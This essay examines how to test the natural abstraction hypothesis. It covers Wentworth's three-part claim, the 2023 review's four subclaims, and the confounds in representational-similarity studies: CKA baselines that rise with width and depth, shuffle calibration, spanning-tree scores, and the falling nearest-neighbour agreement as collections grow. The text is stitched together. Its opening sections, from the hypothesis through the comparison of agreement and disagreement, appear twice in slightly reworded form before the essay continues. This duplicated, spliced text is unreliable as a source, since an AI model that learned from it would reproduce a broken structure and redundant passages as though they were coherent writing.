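# Confounds and Falsification Criteria in Tests of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis

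## What the hypothesis claims and why its tests are ambiguous

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the physical world has a limited set of good high-level summaries, and that a wide variety of minds and learning machines will come to use roughly the same ones. In April 2021, John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), announced a project to test it. He cared about the answer because human values concern trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever quantum fields. If an AI system that learned about the world on its own has also arrived at the concept of a tree, engineers can hope to find that concept inside the system and point to it. If the system's concepts are too unlike ours, they can't, and much alignment work gets harder.

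Whether the hypothesis is true is mainly an empirical question, and many results seem relevant to it. Separately trained AI systems often converge on similar representations, which sometimes also resemble those in human brains. But two systems can converge because they were trained on the same photographs or share an architecture, and they can diverge because one was too small to learn much. Each of these is a confound, a factor other than the structure of the world that could have produced the result.

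### What a gear leaves out

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information needed for some predictions and discards the rest. For example, a 100-gram steel gear turning in a gearbox contains roughly 10^24 atoms, each with its own position and velocity. To predict what the next gear will do, a mechanic needs the first gear's angle and rotation speed. To predict whether the metal will swell or the oil will thin, she also needs the temperature. The motion of any single atom helps with neither prediction, because the atom jostles its neighbors, they jostle theirs, and within a short distance noise wipes out the information about the first atom's motion.

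As Wentworth puts it, very little of the information in a chunk of the world is relevant far away from it. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he illustrated this with the water bottle on his desk. The bottle contains roughly a mole of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

This is also the main reason to expect different minds to agree. A robot arm and a mechanic work with a gearbox for different purposes, but the same few quantities have any effect at a distance, so both must rely on those quantities for prediction and control. A natural abstraction is one of these quantities, an abstraction that many different systems converge on because of how the world is structured.

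### Three parts, then four

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the world abstracts well, meaning that for most physical systems, the information about the system that is relevant far away is much smaller than the system itself. The second is that a wide variety of cognitive systems learn and use approximately the same summaries of this information. The third is that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language.

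Any of the three claims could fail alone. The world might abstract well while different learners each learned a different useful summary. Or learners might all agree on "tree" but differ on "justice", a concept that probably owes a lot to human social instincts. A reader raised roughly that concern in a comment on Wentworth's announcement, and Wentworth has treated human values as a more doubtful case than the things that people value.

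Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who published a long review of Wentworth's work in March 2023, thought the middle claim needed cutting finer. They set the first one aside as background, since some version of it is hardly contentious, and divided the rest into four:

- 1a: most cognitive systems learn subsets of one relatively small set of abstractions.
- 1b: that set is roughly discrete.
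- 1c: most general-purpose cognitive systems can learn all of it.
- 1d: humans and machine-learning models both draw on it.

Under subclaim 1a, different systems may track different properties of a gear, such as its rotation speed, mass or temperature, but practically none will track the thermal motion of one particular atom. It is less clear which systems the subclaim covers. At the time of the review, Wentworth guessed "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", a description meant to include both brains shaped by evolution and networks shaped by training.

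Discreteness (1b) is easy to overlook, but without it two minds could have concepts that are close without ever being the same. Suppose one system tracks a gear's rotation speed ω and its temperature T, while another tracks only the blend ω^α · T^β for some exponents α and β. Varying the exponents gives endlessly many summaries, each slightly different from the next. Under 1b, the list of abstractions includes speed and temperature but not these blends. Wentworth's analogy is a scatter of points in six clumps. A clustering program might find all six, or group them into three columns or two rows, and it might draw the edges slightly differently each time, but there is no continuous range of answers between two clusters and six. Chan, Lang and Jenner add that we should expect discreteness to be only approximate, with a small blur around each abstraction.

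Snow is the standard example for 1c. People who have never left a tropical island have no concept of snow, but they would form one within minutes of standing on a snowy hillside. If all general-purpose minds can acquire every abstraction on the list this way, then a future AI system might use concepts that people currently lack, but few that people could never acquire. There may be a few because a much larger mind may keep track of more detail than a human can. Subclaim 1d is that humans and present-day machine learning systems belong to this class of minds. This doesn't imply that people already use every natural abstraction.

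The same review separates these claims from a mathematical proposal about what natural abstractions are. The proposal defines them as functions of redundant information, meaning information that is repeated in many places in the world. For example, one can estimate a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of the gear, by averaging the motion of the atoms there and measuring the distance to the axle, but no distant patch reveals the velocity of a given atom. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) develops a later form of the idea, with conditions that guarantee one agent's hidden variables can be translated into another's. The proposal could be wrong even if 1a to 1d are right, and most of the commonly cited experiments bear on 1a to 1d.

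### Looking inside a network

The learners in these experiments are mostly artificial neural networks. A network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its input, such as a photograph, is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the output. The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the output with a target (the right label, or the next word of a text), computes how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Nothing in this procedure specifies which concepts the network should use.

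A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that a layer produces for it. If the layer has a thousand units, the representation is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks*, from a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes a small network that receives images of a car and learns to predict the next frame from the car's current state and a push to the left or right. When the researchers plotted the representations of many images, the points lay along a curve, and neighboring places on the curve represented neighboring positions of the car. This suggests that the network uses the curve to encode position. The researchers tested this interpretation by moving a representation along the curve and checking whether the car moved in the predicted image.

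A feature is a property that a network encodes in an identifiable part or direction of its activity. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) starts from the observation that concepts often correspond to consistent directions in the space of activity, in both brains and artificial networks.

Unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, and the networks' layers may differ in width, so experimenters usually show both networks the same inputs and compare the two resulting sets of points. The networks agree to the extent that, for example, both place huskies near wolves and far from fire engines. A similarity score condenses thousands of such agreements into one number. A more demanding approach is to look for a translation that turns one network's points into the other's. *Representing Beauty* (2025) cites work that did this between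 models without any matched pairs of examples to learn from.

Wentworth says that matching predictions would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis, because it is about internal structure and two systems can behave identically while working differently inside. His extreme case, from the AXRP interview, is a system that encrypts all its input and decrypts its output. Its behavior could be optimal even though everything in between would be noise. Chan, Lang and Jenner make a related objection to Wentworth's mathematics. A scrambling function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse preserves all the information, so mathematically the scrambled and plain versions contain the same abstraction, even though nobody could recover the plain version from the scrambled one in practice. When people say that two systems share a concept, they normally mean that translating between them is reasonably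 easy, so it matters whether an experiment measured how easy translation is.

### Agreement and disagreement both have other causes

If two networks agree on a good measure, the hypothesis's explanation is that the world pushed both of them to the same summaries. The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* offers another explanation, using an analogy from biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have nearly the same shape despite very different ancestors. Living in water explains only part of this, because all three also have a spine. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like a shark. On this view, agreement among learners is real and often useful, and it shows what happens to learners with similar equipment under similar pressures, but it doesn't by itself show that the shared concept is a feature of the world.

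A reader of the essay replied that the distinction between "convergent under shared pressures" and "natural" may be small. If the only pressures that matter are to predict well and to use little time and memory, then practically every mind is under them, and the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. That seems right to me insofar as a pressure on all minds is not a confound.

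## What the hypothesis claims and why its tests are ambiguous

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the physical world has a limited set of good high-level summaries, and that a wide variety of minds and learning machines will come to use roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), announced a project to test the hypothesis in April 2021. He cared about the answer because human values concern trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever quantum fields. If an AI system learns the concept of a tree on its own, engineers can hope to find that concept inside the system and refer to it. If the system's concepts are very different from ours, they can't, and much alignment work becomes harder.

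Whether the hypothesis is true is mainly an empirical question, and many existing results look relevant. Separately trained AI systems often develop similar representations (convergence), which sometimes also resemble those in human brains. But these results can have confounds, which are factors other than the structure of the world that could have produced them. Two systems can converge because they were trained on the same photographs or have the same architecture, and they can develop different representations (divergence) because one was too small to learn much.

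### What a summary of a gear leaves out

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information needed for some predictions and discards the rest. For example, a hundred-gram steel gear turning in a gearbox contains roughly 10^24 atoms, each with its own position and velocity. To predict what the next gear will do, a mechanic needs the gear's angle and rotation speed. She also needs the temperature to predict whether the metal will swell or the oil will thin. The motion of any single atom helps with neither prediction, because the atom jostles its neighbors, they jostle theirs, and within a short distance noise wipes out the information about the first atom's motion.

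As Wentworth puts it, very little of the information in a chunk of the world is relevant far away from it. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gave the example of a water bottle beside him. The bottle contains something like a mole of particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

This is also the main reason to expect different minds to agree. A robot arm and a mechanic may use a gearbox for different purposes, but the same few quantities have any effect at a distance in both cases, and whatever either tries to predict or control depends on them. A natural abstraction is one of these quantities. If the hypothesis is right, many different systems converge on it because of how the world is structured.

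### Three parts, then four

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, split the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the world abstracts well, meaning that for most physical systems the information relevant far away is much smaller than the system. The second is that a wide variety of cognitive systems learn and use approximately the same summaries. The third is that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language.

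Some of these claims could be true while others are false. The world might abstract well even if different learners each picked up a different useful summary. Or the learners might all agree on "tree" but differ on "justice", a concept that probably owes a lot to human social instincts. A reader raised roughly that concern in a comment on Wentworth's announcement, and Wentworth has treated human values as a more doubtful case of natural abstraction than the things people value.

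Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who published a long review of Wentworth's work in March 2023, cut the claims about learners finer. They set the first claim aside as background, since some version of it is hardly contentious, and divided the rest into four:

- 1a: most cognitive systems learn subsets of one relatively small set of abstractions.
- 1b: that set is roughly discrete.
- 1c: most general-purpose cognitive systems can learn all of it.
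- 1d: humans and machine-learning models both draw on it.

Subclaim 1a limits what systems will track. One system may track a gear's rotation speed, another its mass, and a third its temperature, but practically none will track the thermal motion of one particular atom. It is less clear which systems the subclaim covers. At the time of the review, Wentworth guessed "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include both evolved brains and trained networks.

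Discreteness (1b) is important and easy to overlook. Suppose one system tracks a gear's rotation speed ω and its temperature T, while another tracks only the blend ω^α · T^β for some exponents α and β. Varying the exponents gives infinitely many summaries, each slightly different from the next, so two minds could have concepts that are close but never the same. Under 1b this doesn't happen, because speed and temperature are on the list of natural abstractions and the blends aren't. Wentworth's analogy is a scatter of points in six clumps. A clustering program might find all six, or group them into three columns or two rows, and it may draw the edges slightly differently each time, but there is no continuous range of answers between two clusters and six. Chan, Lang and Jenner add that we should expect a small blur around each abstraction rather than perfect discreteness.

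Snow is the standard example for 1c. People who have never left a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but they would soon form one on a snowy hillside. If all general-purpose minds can learn every concept on the list in this way, then a future AI system might use concepts that people currently lack, but few that people could never acquire. There may be some of the latter because a much larger mind may keep track of more detail than a human can. Subclaim 1d includes humans and present-day machine learning in the class. It does not require that people already use every natural abstraction.

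The same review separates all of this from a mathematical proposal about what natural abstractions are. The proposal could be wrong even if 1a to 1d are right. It defines natural abstractions as functions of redundant information, meaning information that is repeated in many places. For example, one can estimate a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of the gear, by averaging the motion of the atoms there and measuring the distance to the axle, but one cannot estimate a particular atom's velocity from a distant patch. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a later form of the idea, with conditions that guarantee that one agent can translate its hidden variables into another's.

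### Looking inside a network

The learners in these experiments are mostly artificial neural networks. A network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer, until the last layer produces an output. The weights start random. During training, a program compares the output with a target (the right label, or the next word of a text), computes how each weight contributed to the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The target specifies the final output but not what the layers in between compute.

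A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that a layer produces for that input. If the layer has a thousand units, the list can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a small network that learns to predict the next image of a simulated car from the car's current state and a push to the left or right. When the researchers plotted the representations of many images, the points lay along a curve, with neighboring points corresponding to neighboring positions of the car. The obvious interpretation is that the network encodes position along this curve. To test it, they moved a representation along the curve and checked whether the car moved in the predicted image.

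A feature is a property that a network encodes in an identifiable part or direction of its activity. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) starts from the observation that concepts often correspond to consistent directions in activity space, in both brains and artificial networks.

Experimenters usually compare two networks by showing both the same inputs and comparing the two sets of activations, treated as points in space. They can't match the networks unit by unit, because unit 17 in one has no particular relation to unit 17 in the other, and the layers may differ in width. If both networks put huskies near wolves and far from fire engines, they agree to that extent, and a similarity score condenses thousands of such agreements into one number. A more demanding approach is to look for a translation that turns one network's points into the other's. *Representing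 Beauty* (2025) cites work that did this between models without any matched pairs of examples to learn from.

When asked whether it would be enough to show that networks make matching predictions, Wentworth said no, because the hypothesis is about internal structure and two systems can behave identically while working quite differently inside. His extreme example, from the AXRP interview, is a system that encrypts all its inputs and decrypts its outputs, so that its behavior could be optimal even though its internal activity would look like noise.

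Chan, Lang and Jenner raise a related objection to Wentworth's mathematics. A scrambling function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse preserves all the information, so the scrambled and plain versions mathematically contain the same abstraction, even though nobody could in practice recover the plain version from the scrambled one. People who say two systems share a concept normally mean that translating between them is reasonably easy, so it matters whether an experiment measured ease of translation.

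### Agreement and disagreement both have other causes

If a sound measure shows that two networks agree, one explanation is that the world led both to the same summaries. The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* draws another from biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have nearly the same shape but very different ancestors. Living in water explains only part of this, because all three also have a spine. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like a shark. On this view, agreement among learners is real and often useful, but it shows what happens to learners with similar equipment under similar pressures and leaves open whether the shared concept belongs to the world.

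A reader of the essay replied that "convergent under shared pressures" may mean much the same as "natural". If the only pressures that matter are to predict well and to use little time and memory, then practically every mind is under them. This reply is fair up to a point, since a pressure on all minds is not a confound, but whatever is peculiar to the systems tested can still confound the results.

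*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis that draws on fourteen research works, reports that the internal geometry of networks converges across vision, language, reinforcement learning and neuroscience, in both small and very large models. But the thesis limits this finding to networks that learn from semantically related data and have sufficiently general training objectives. A skeptic asked why unrelated networks agree would first point to related data and similar objectives.

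Comparisons with people have the same difficulty. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that brain activity in native speakers of three languages aligns along conceptual features that the languages share and that language models also encode. Its discussion section gives one possible reason, which is that many cultures have similar family structures and so may arrive at similar concepts of a parent. This similarity could be treated as part of the structure of the world or as a confound. Wentworth has accepted that a concept can become natural because enough influential agents use it, since anyone predicting those agents then needs it. So a network that learns "parent" from human text may have found a real regularity, but it is a regularity in people, and we would have no reason to expect the same concept in a learner that had never encountered them.

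Disagreement between systems is no easier to interpret. Subclaim 1a by itself only requires each system to learn a subset of the list, so it could hold even if two systems had no concept in common. Even a system that can learn the whole list may not have done so yet. Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* describes work in which the best representation is simple and compressed early in learning and more detailed later. The researchers found this predicted trend in artificial networks and in recordings from rat brains. A beginner and a more experienced learner in the same world should therefore differ, even if their representations will eventually converge.

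*Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025) addresses this doubt. It compares how more than 200 trained networks, macaques, children and adults in the United States, and adults of the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia, performed three visual matching tasks. As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices, like the monkeys', diverged further from the human ones. This divergence alone is consistent with a fundamental difference in kind, but also with the paper's suggestion that such networks may resemble an earlier stage on the way to human abstraction.

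A hypothesis rarely implies a test result on its own, which is an old problem in the philosophy of science. Getting from "these abstractions are natural" to "these two networks will agree" requires auxiliary assumptions that both networks were capable enough, that both saw enough of the relevant part of the world, and that the score measures the right thing. When the prediction fails, any of these assumptions could be wrong instead of the hypothesis. One reader of the 2023 review complained that he could explain away every missing abstraction because the hypothesis is only about "most" systems. He had a point, and the hypothesis needs versions for which the refuting results are specified in advance.

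### An invented example with numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much the ambiguity costs. The figures here are invented, and only the pattern matters. Let H be the hypothesis and C the observation that two networks converge. Then

P(H given C) = P(C given H) · P(H) / [P(C given H) · P(H) + P(C given not-H) · P(not-H)].

Suppose an experimenter gives H a probability of 0.5, and convergence is 90% likely if H is true. If the two networks trained on the same data, and that data would have made them converge 80% of the time even if H were false, observing convergence raises the probability of H only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. If the networks had so little else in common that convergence without H was only 20% likely, the same observation would raise it to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

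The same calculation applies to divergence, whose probabilities are one minus those of convergence. In the shared-data experiment, divergence has a probability of 0.1 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false, so observing it lowers belief in H to about 0.33. In the cleaner experiment, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, and belief falls to about 0.11. Separating the data makes both outcomes more informative.

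The 90% figure is also questionable because it depends on the auxiliary assumptions. Suppose the data were separate but the networks were small and half-trained, so that convergence would occur only half the time even if H were true. Divergence would then lower belief in H only to about 0.38.

| Invented experiment | Chance of convergence if H is true | Chance if H is false | Belief after convergence | Belief after divergence |
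|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable networks, shared data | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Capable networks, little in common | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weak networks, little in common | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

Running many weak experiments helps much only if they are independent. Fourteen independent results of the shared-data kind, all showing convergence, would raise belief in the hypothesis from 0.5 to about 0.84. But if all fourteen have a common cause, such as training on the same internet photographs, the first result already provides most of the evidence, and belief stays not far above 0.53.

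### The test that Wentworth had in mind

Wentworth's 2021 plan would have avoided much of this. He wanted to compute the abstractions of a simulated system from its physics, by working out which information survives at a distance. Only then would he train networks on the system and look for those abstractions inside them. The end product was to be an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that takes in an environment and returns its abstractions in a standard format. Researchers could use such a tool to compare a learner with the world, rather than comparing learners with each other and having to argue about why they match.

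In a follow-up to the announcement, Wentworth began testing the hypothesis on random networks of variables with simple linear relations. He picked two distant regions of 110 variables each and measured how much information either gave about the other. The shared information had between three and ten dimensions, depending on how one counts. This supports the claim that such worlds abstract well, but it could hardly bear on human concepts, since people have no concepts for the parts of a random graph.

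The exact calculation is intractable for realistic systems, and the project turned toward theory. Almost two years after the announcement, Chan, Lang and Jenner found that there still had been no major empirical test, and called this worrying for a hypothesis that its own author regards as mostly empirical. (Wentworth answered that he had run small experiments and was after the right answer more than a defensible one.)

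Work published since then looks similar. Later posts under LessWrong's *natural abstraction* tag include *Natural Latents: The Math* from December 2023 and *Natural Latents: The Concepts* from March 2024, both theoretical. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an undated survey entry, estimates that the field has one to ten full-time researchers, and most of the outputs it lists are also theoretical. Neither list is presented as complete, so both may omit a direct test.

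Wentworth and Lorell nonetheless see "ample empirical evidence" of convergence, and the forum version of *Natural Latents* lists it. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so people must already share most of their candidate concepts. Networks contain a lot of structure that people can interpret. It also works surprisingly well to graft parts of one network onto another, or to merge two, which fits with a 2024 comparison of many models by Minyoung Huh and colleagues. All of this is evidence that learners agree. But babies belong to the same species, networks and people share a culture's text and pictures, and networks usually share data and design with other networks. Each item therefore belongs somewhere between the top two rows of the table, and people disagree about where each one falls.

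## How similarity scores can show convergence that is not there

The study that people cite most often for convergence compared models that learned from text with models that learned from pictures. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether pictures that lay close together in one model had captions that lay close together in the other. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. Most of these vision models had never learned from captions. (Those that had, from a family called CLIP, matched the language models better still.)

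A second comparison covered 78 vision models and used 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on many of 19 benchmark tasks resembled each other more than the weak models did.

Huh and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", and named the idea after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of things. It is a close relative of the natural abstraction hypothesis, though it makes no claim about a discrete list of concepts or about the words people use. They proposed three causes:

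- Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, so training on more tasks leaves less room to differ.
- If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to reach it.
- Networks prefer simple fits to their data, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

All three explanations are needed only if the agreement is real. The best score between a vision model and a language model was 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with most of the differences still unexplained.

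### Two scores

The first score to know is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Suppose both networks receive the same n inputs. For each network, make a table with n rows and n columns, in which the entry for inputs i and j is the dot product of their representations (multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results). The entry is large when the network responds to the two inputs in a similar way. Call the tables K and L, and write K̄ and L̄ for the same tables after subtracting the averages. Then

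HSIC(K, L) = trace(K̄ L̄) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) ).

The trace multiplies each entry of one table by the matching entry of the other and adds up the products. HSIC stands for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a standard measure of whether two sets of data are related. Dividing by the square root puts the result between 0 and 1, so CKA is roughly a correlation between the two tables. Every pair of inputs contributes to the score, including pairs of unrelated inputs.

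The other score, mutual nearest neighbors or mKNN, ignores most of the table. For each input i, list the k inputs closest to it in the first network, N_k^X(i), and the k closest in the second, N_k^Y(i). The score is the average share of neighbors that appear on both lists:

mKNN = (1/n) · Σ_i |N_k^X(i) ∩ N_k^Y(i)| / k.

With k = 10, a score of 0.16 means the two lists of ten neighbors share 1.6 items on average. The neighbors' order and distances don't affect the score.

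Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and saw only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They switched to mKNN, arguing that CKA is too strict because it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. The argument is sensible, and they disclosed the choice and published results for the alternatives, but choosing a score after seeing which one shows the trend still calls for some caution.

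### Why unrelated networks can score high

A similarity score of 0.5 means little without the null baseline, which is the score two unrelated networks would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this baseline can be far above zero for CKA.

If both networks' representations are replaced with random numbers, a unit in the first network is unrelated to any unit in the second, but their correlation over a finite sample of n inputs will almost never be exactly zero. The square of that correlation will be about 1/(n − 1) on average. CKA in effect adds up these squares over all pairs of units, and they can't cancel out because squares are never negative. With d_x units in one network and d_y in the other, the expected total is d_x · d_y / (n − 1). CKA then normalizes this total, which leaves a baseline score of order d/n, where d is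 the width of the representations.

For two sets of pure noise with the same width d, measured on n inputs, a short calculation gives an expected CKA of about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, two networks that have nothing in common would score about 0.5 if each had 1,024 units and about 0.8 if each had 4,096. Real networks concentrate their activity in fewer directions than noise does, so their baselines are lower. But the baseline still tends to rise with width, and the more capable models in these comparisons are usually wider. Across the models that Huh and colleagues compared, d/n ranges from 0.19 to 8.

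The baseline of mKNN doesn't depend on width. If the two networks are unrelated, each of an input's ten neighbors in one network has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among its ten neighbors in the other, so the expected score is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is low in absolute terms but about sixteen times the score expected by chance.

Depth also inflates scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model to compare with which layer of a vision model, so researchers usually compare all of them and report the best match. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model give 384 pairs of layers. The highest of 384 noisy scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 24, even when none of them reflects real similarity. Under mild assumptions, this excess grows slowly, no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. But it adds to the baseline from width,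 and deep models tend to be wide. When Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models made of pure noise, the best CKA score was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

Capability, width and depth increase together in the models that researchers compare. So a similarity score that rises with width and depth will also rise with capability, whether or not the models share anything.

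### Shuffling the pairs to find zero

The remedy is to shuffle the captions among the pictures at random and recompute the score. This breaks the correspondence between pictures and captions but leaves each model's width, depth and arrangement of points unchanged, so the remaining score is the baseline.

Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their simulations. They took as a threshold c roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, and rescaled the observed score s so that the threshold becomes zero and a perfect match stays at one:

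calibrated score = max( (s − c) / (1 − c), 0 ).

In an invented example, a pair of narrow models has a raw CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.45, which gives a calibrated score of 0.09. A pair of wide models has a raw CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.58, which gives 0.05. The wide models appear to agree more than the narrow ones before calibration, but less after it.

When researchers report the best match over all layers, they have to shuffle every layer in the same way, pick the best match again after each shuffle, and compare the real best match with the shuffled ones. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the best removes only some of the inflation. On simulated data with no relationship, the full procedure gave false positives at most 5% of the time, as intended, and it still detected a shared signal when there was one.

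Gröger and colleagues then repeated the 2024 comparison with the same 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after one is rotated to fit the other as well as possible, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85.

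Gröger and colleagues describe the trend in the global scores as having largely disappeared after calibration. The calibrated correlation of 0.45 still accounts for about 20% of the variation, compared with about 74% for the raw correlation. The headline 2024 result used mKNN and survived calibration. Studies that rely on CKA and similar scores are weakened more. The researchers therefore present their work as a refinement of the hypothesis. In their "Aristotelian" version, networks converge on which items are near which. They found no such agreement about distances, even short ones. A variant of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs showed no alignment after calibration.

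A calibrated score above zero shows only that two networks are related in some way. Two networks that both separate animals from buildings will easily score above zero, however much they differ otherwise, and the shuffling doesn't show why they are related.

### Relations and distances

CKA and mKNN differ in two ways, which confounds the contrast between them. mKNN compares only close neighbors, while CKA compares all the points. mKNN also uses only the identity of the neighbors, while CKA uses numerical similarities. If one score still shows convergence after calibration and the other doesn't, either difference could be the reason. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this confound.

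Separating the two required a score that covers the whole data set but ignores distances. A study by You and colleagues used minimum spanning trees. If each of the 1,024 items is a town, the tree connects all the towns using the least possible total length of road. This always takes 1,023 roads, with no loops. The study built one tree from the vision model's distances and another from the language model's, and the score is the share of roads that appear in both.

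After calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance on both mKNN and the tree score, and both scores generally rose with model size. The two scores were almost interchangeable, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

Next they added distances, without changing which links they compared. A link that appears in both models now earns full credit only if its length is the same in both. If D_X and D_Y are the two lengths, each divided by a typical large distance in its own model, the credit is

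w = exp( −|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ ),

where τ is a tolerance. The table gives the credit for a link whose two lengths differ by 10%, and the share of the original score that remained on average across the 204 pairs.

| Tolerance τ | Credit for a 10% difference | Score kept, nearest neighbors | Score kept, spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
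| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this decline is automatic, because a stricter rule can only take credit away. The link with capability also weakened, which is more informative. As the tolerance shrank, larger models had a smaller advantage over smaller ones, both on close neighbors and on the tree. The two scales differed mainly at the strictest settings. At τ = 0.0001, about 90% of the model pairs still scored above chance on close neighbors, against 40% on the tree. Language models and video models showed the same general pattern.

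If every shared link differed in length by the same proportion, keeping 39% of the score at τ = 0.1 would correspond to a difference of about 10%. Distances in spaces with hundreds of dimensions tend to be similar, so even a 10% difference may be a large part of the total variation.

The claim about global structure deserves more caution than the claim about distances. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbor, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbor links. Some of the close match between the tree score and mKNN therefore follows from how the tree is built. You et al. note that the tree captures only one form of global structure and that others might behave differently. Their experiment gives good support to the claim about distances, which is that models agree more about which items belong together than about how far apart they are.

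### How fine the agreement is

Both re-analyses used the original 1,024 pictures, a collection so small and varied that it can hide differences between the models. The picture closest to a photograph of a car may show some other vehicle because nothing closer is available, and the caption closest to the car's caption may belong to that same picture for the same reason. The models then agree, even if they would differ on finer distinctions. In a collection of a million pictures, the closest picture may show a car in the same pose, while the closest caption may name the same model of car in a different pose. Both choices are reasonable, but they no longer match because the larger collection allows for these finer distinctions.

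Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection they searched for neighbors from 1,024 items to one million and then to fifteen million. For a standard pair of models (the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA), mKNN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. When they instead set k to 1% of the collection's size, the score stayed about the same.

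These two choices of k test agreement at different levels of detail. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of the collection, a coarse grouping that might be all the vehicles or all the churches. Ten out of fifteen million are fewer than one in a million, and agreement on them would require the models to make nearly the same fine distinctions. Keeping k at ten therefore makes the test harder as the collection grows, while setting it to n/100 repeats the coarse test at every size, which in the largest collection means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbors.

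To check whether any two models would fail the harder test, Koepke and colleagues ran it on pairs of models of the same kind. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA, reading the same captions, agreed on the single nearest neighbor about 60% of the time at every collection size up to a million items. For two sizes of DINOv2, the figure was between 35% and 45%. Agreement between models of the same kind at worst halved over a range in which agreement between vision and language models fell about fiftyfold. Two sizes of one model are an easy comparison because they share a training recipe, but agreement between DINOv2 and a CLIP vision model, which were trained differently, also held up far better than agreement in the vision-language pairs. The decline in the vision-language pairs persisted with larger models, other model families, newly chosen layers, and captions of about 500 words.

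The link with capability depends on k in the same way. With ten neighbors and a million items, more capable language models hardly matched the vision model any better than weaker ones. The trend returned when the comparison used the closest 1% of items as neighbors. So the 2024 trend seems to be a real trend in coarse agreement.

Convergence may also be leveling off. Koepke and colleagues ran the original test on 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models fell below the older models' trend. The trend partly continued when they used the kinds of measure used in 2024, which are closer to plain text prediction. They kept the vision side fixed, so the results don't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

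The agreement that Gröger and colleagues called local in their "Aristotelian" result concerned the closest 1% of a small collection, so on Koepke and colleagues' reading it was coarse. The spanning-tree experiments used the same small collection, so they can't rule out this reading.

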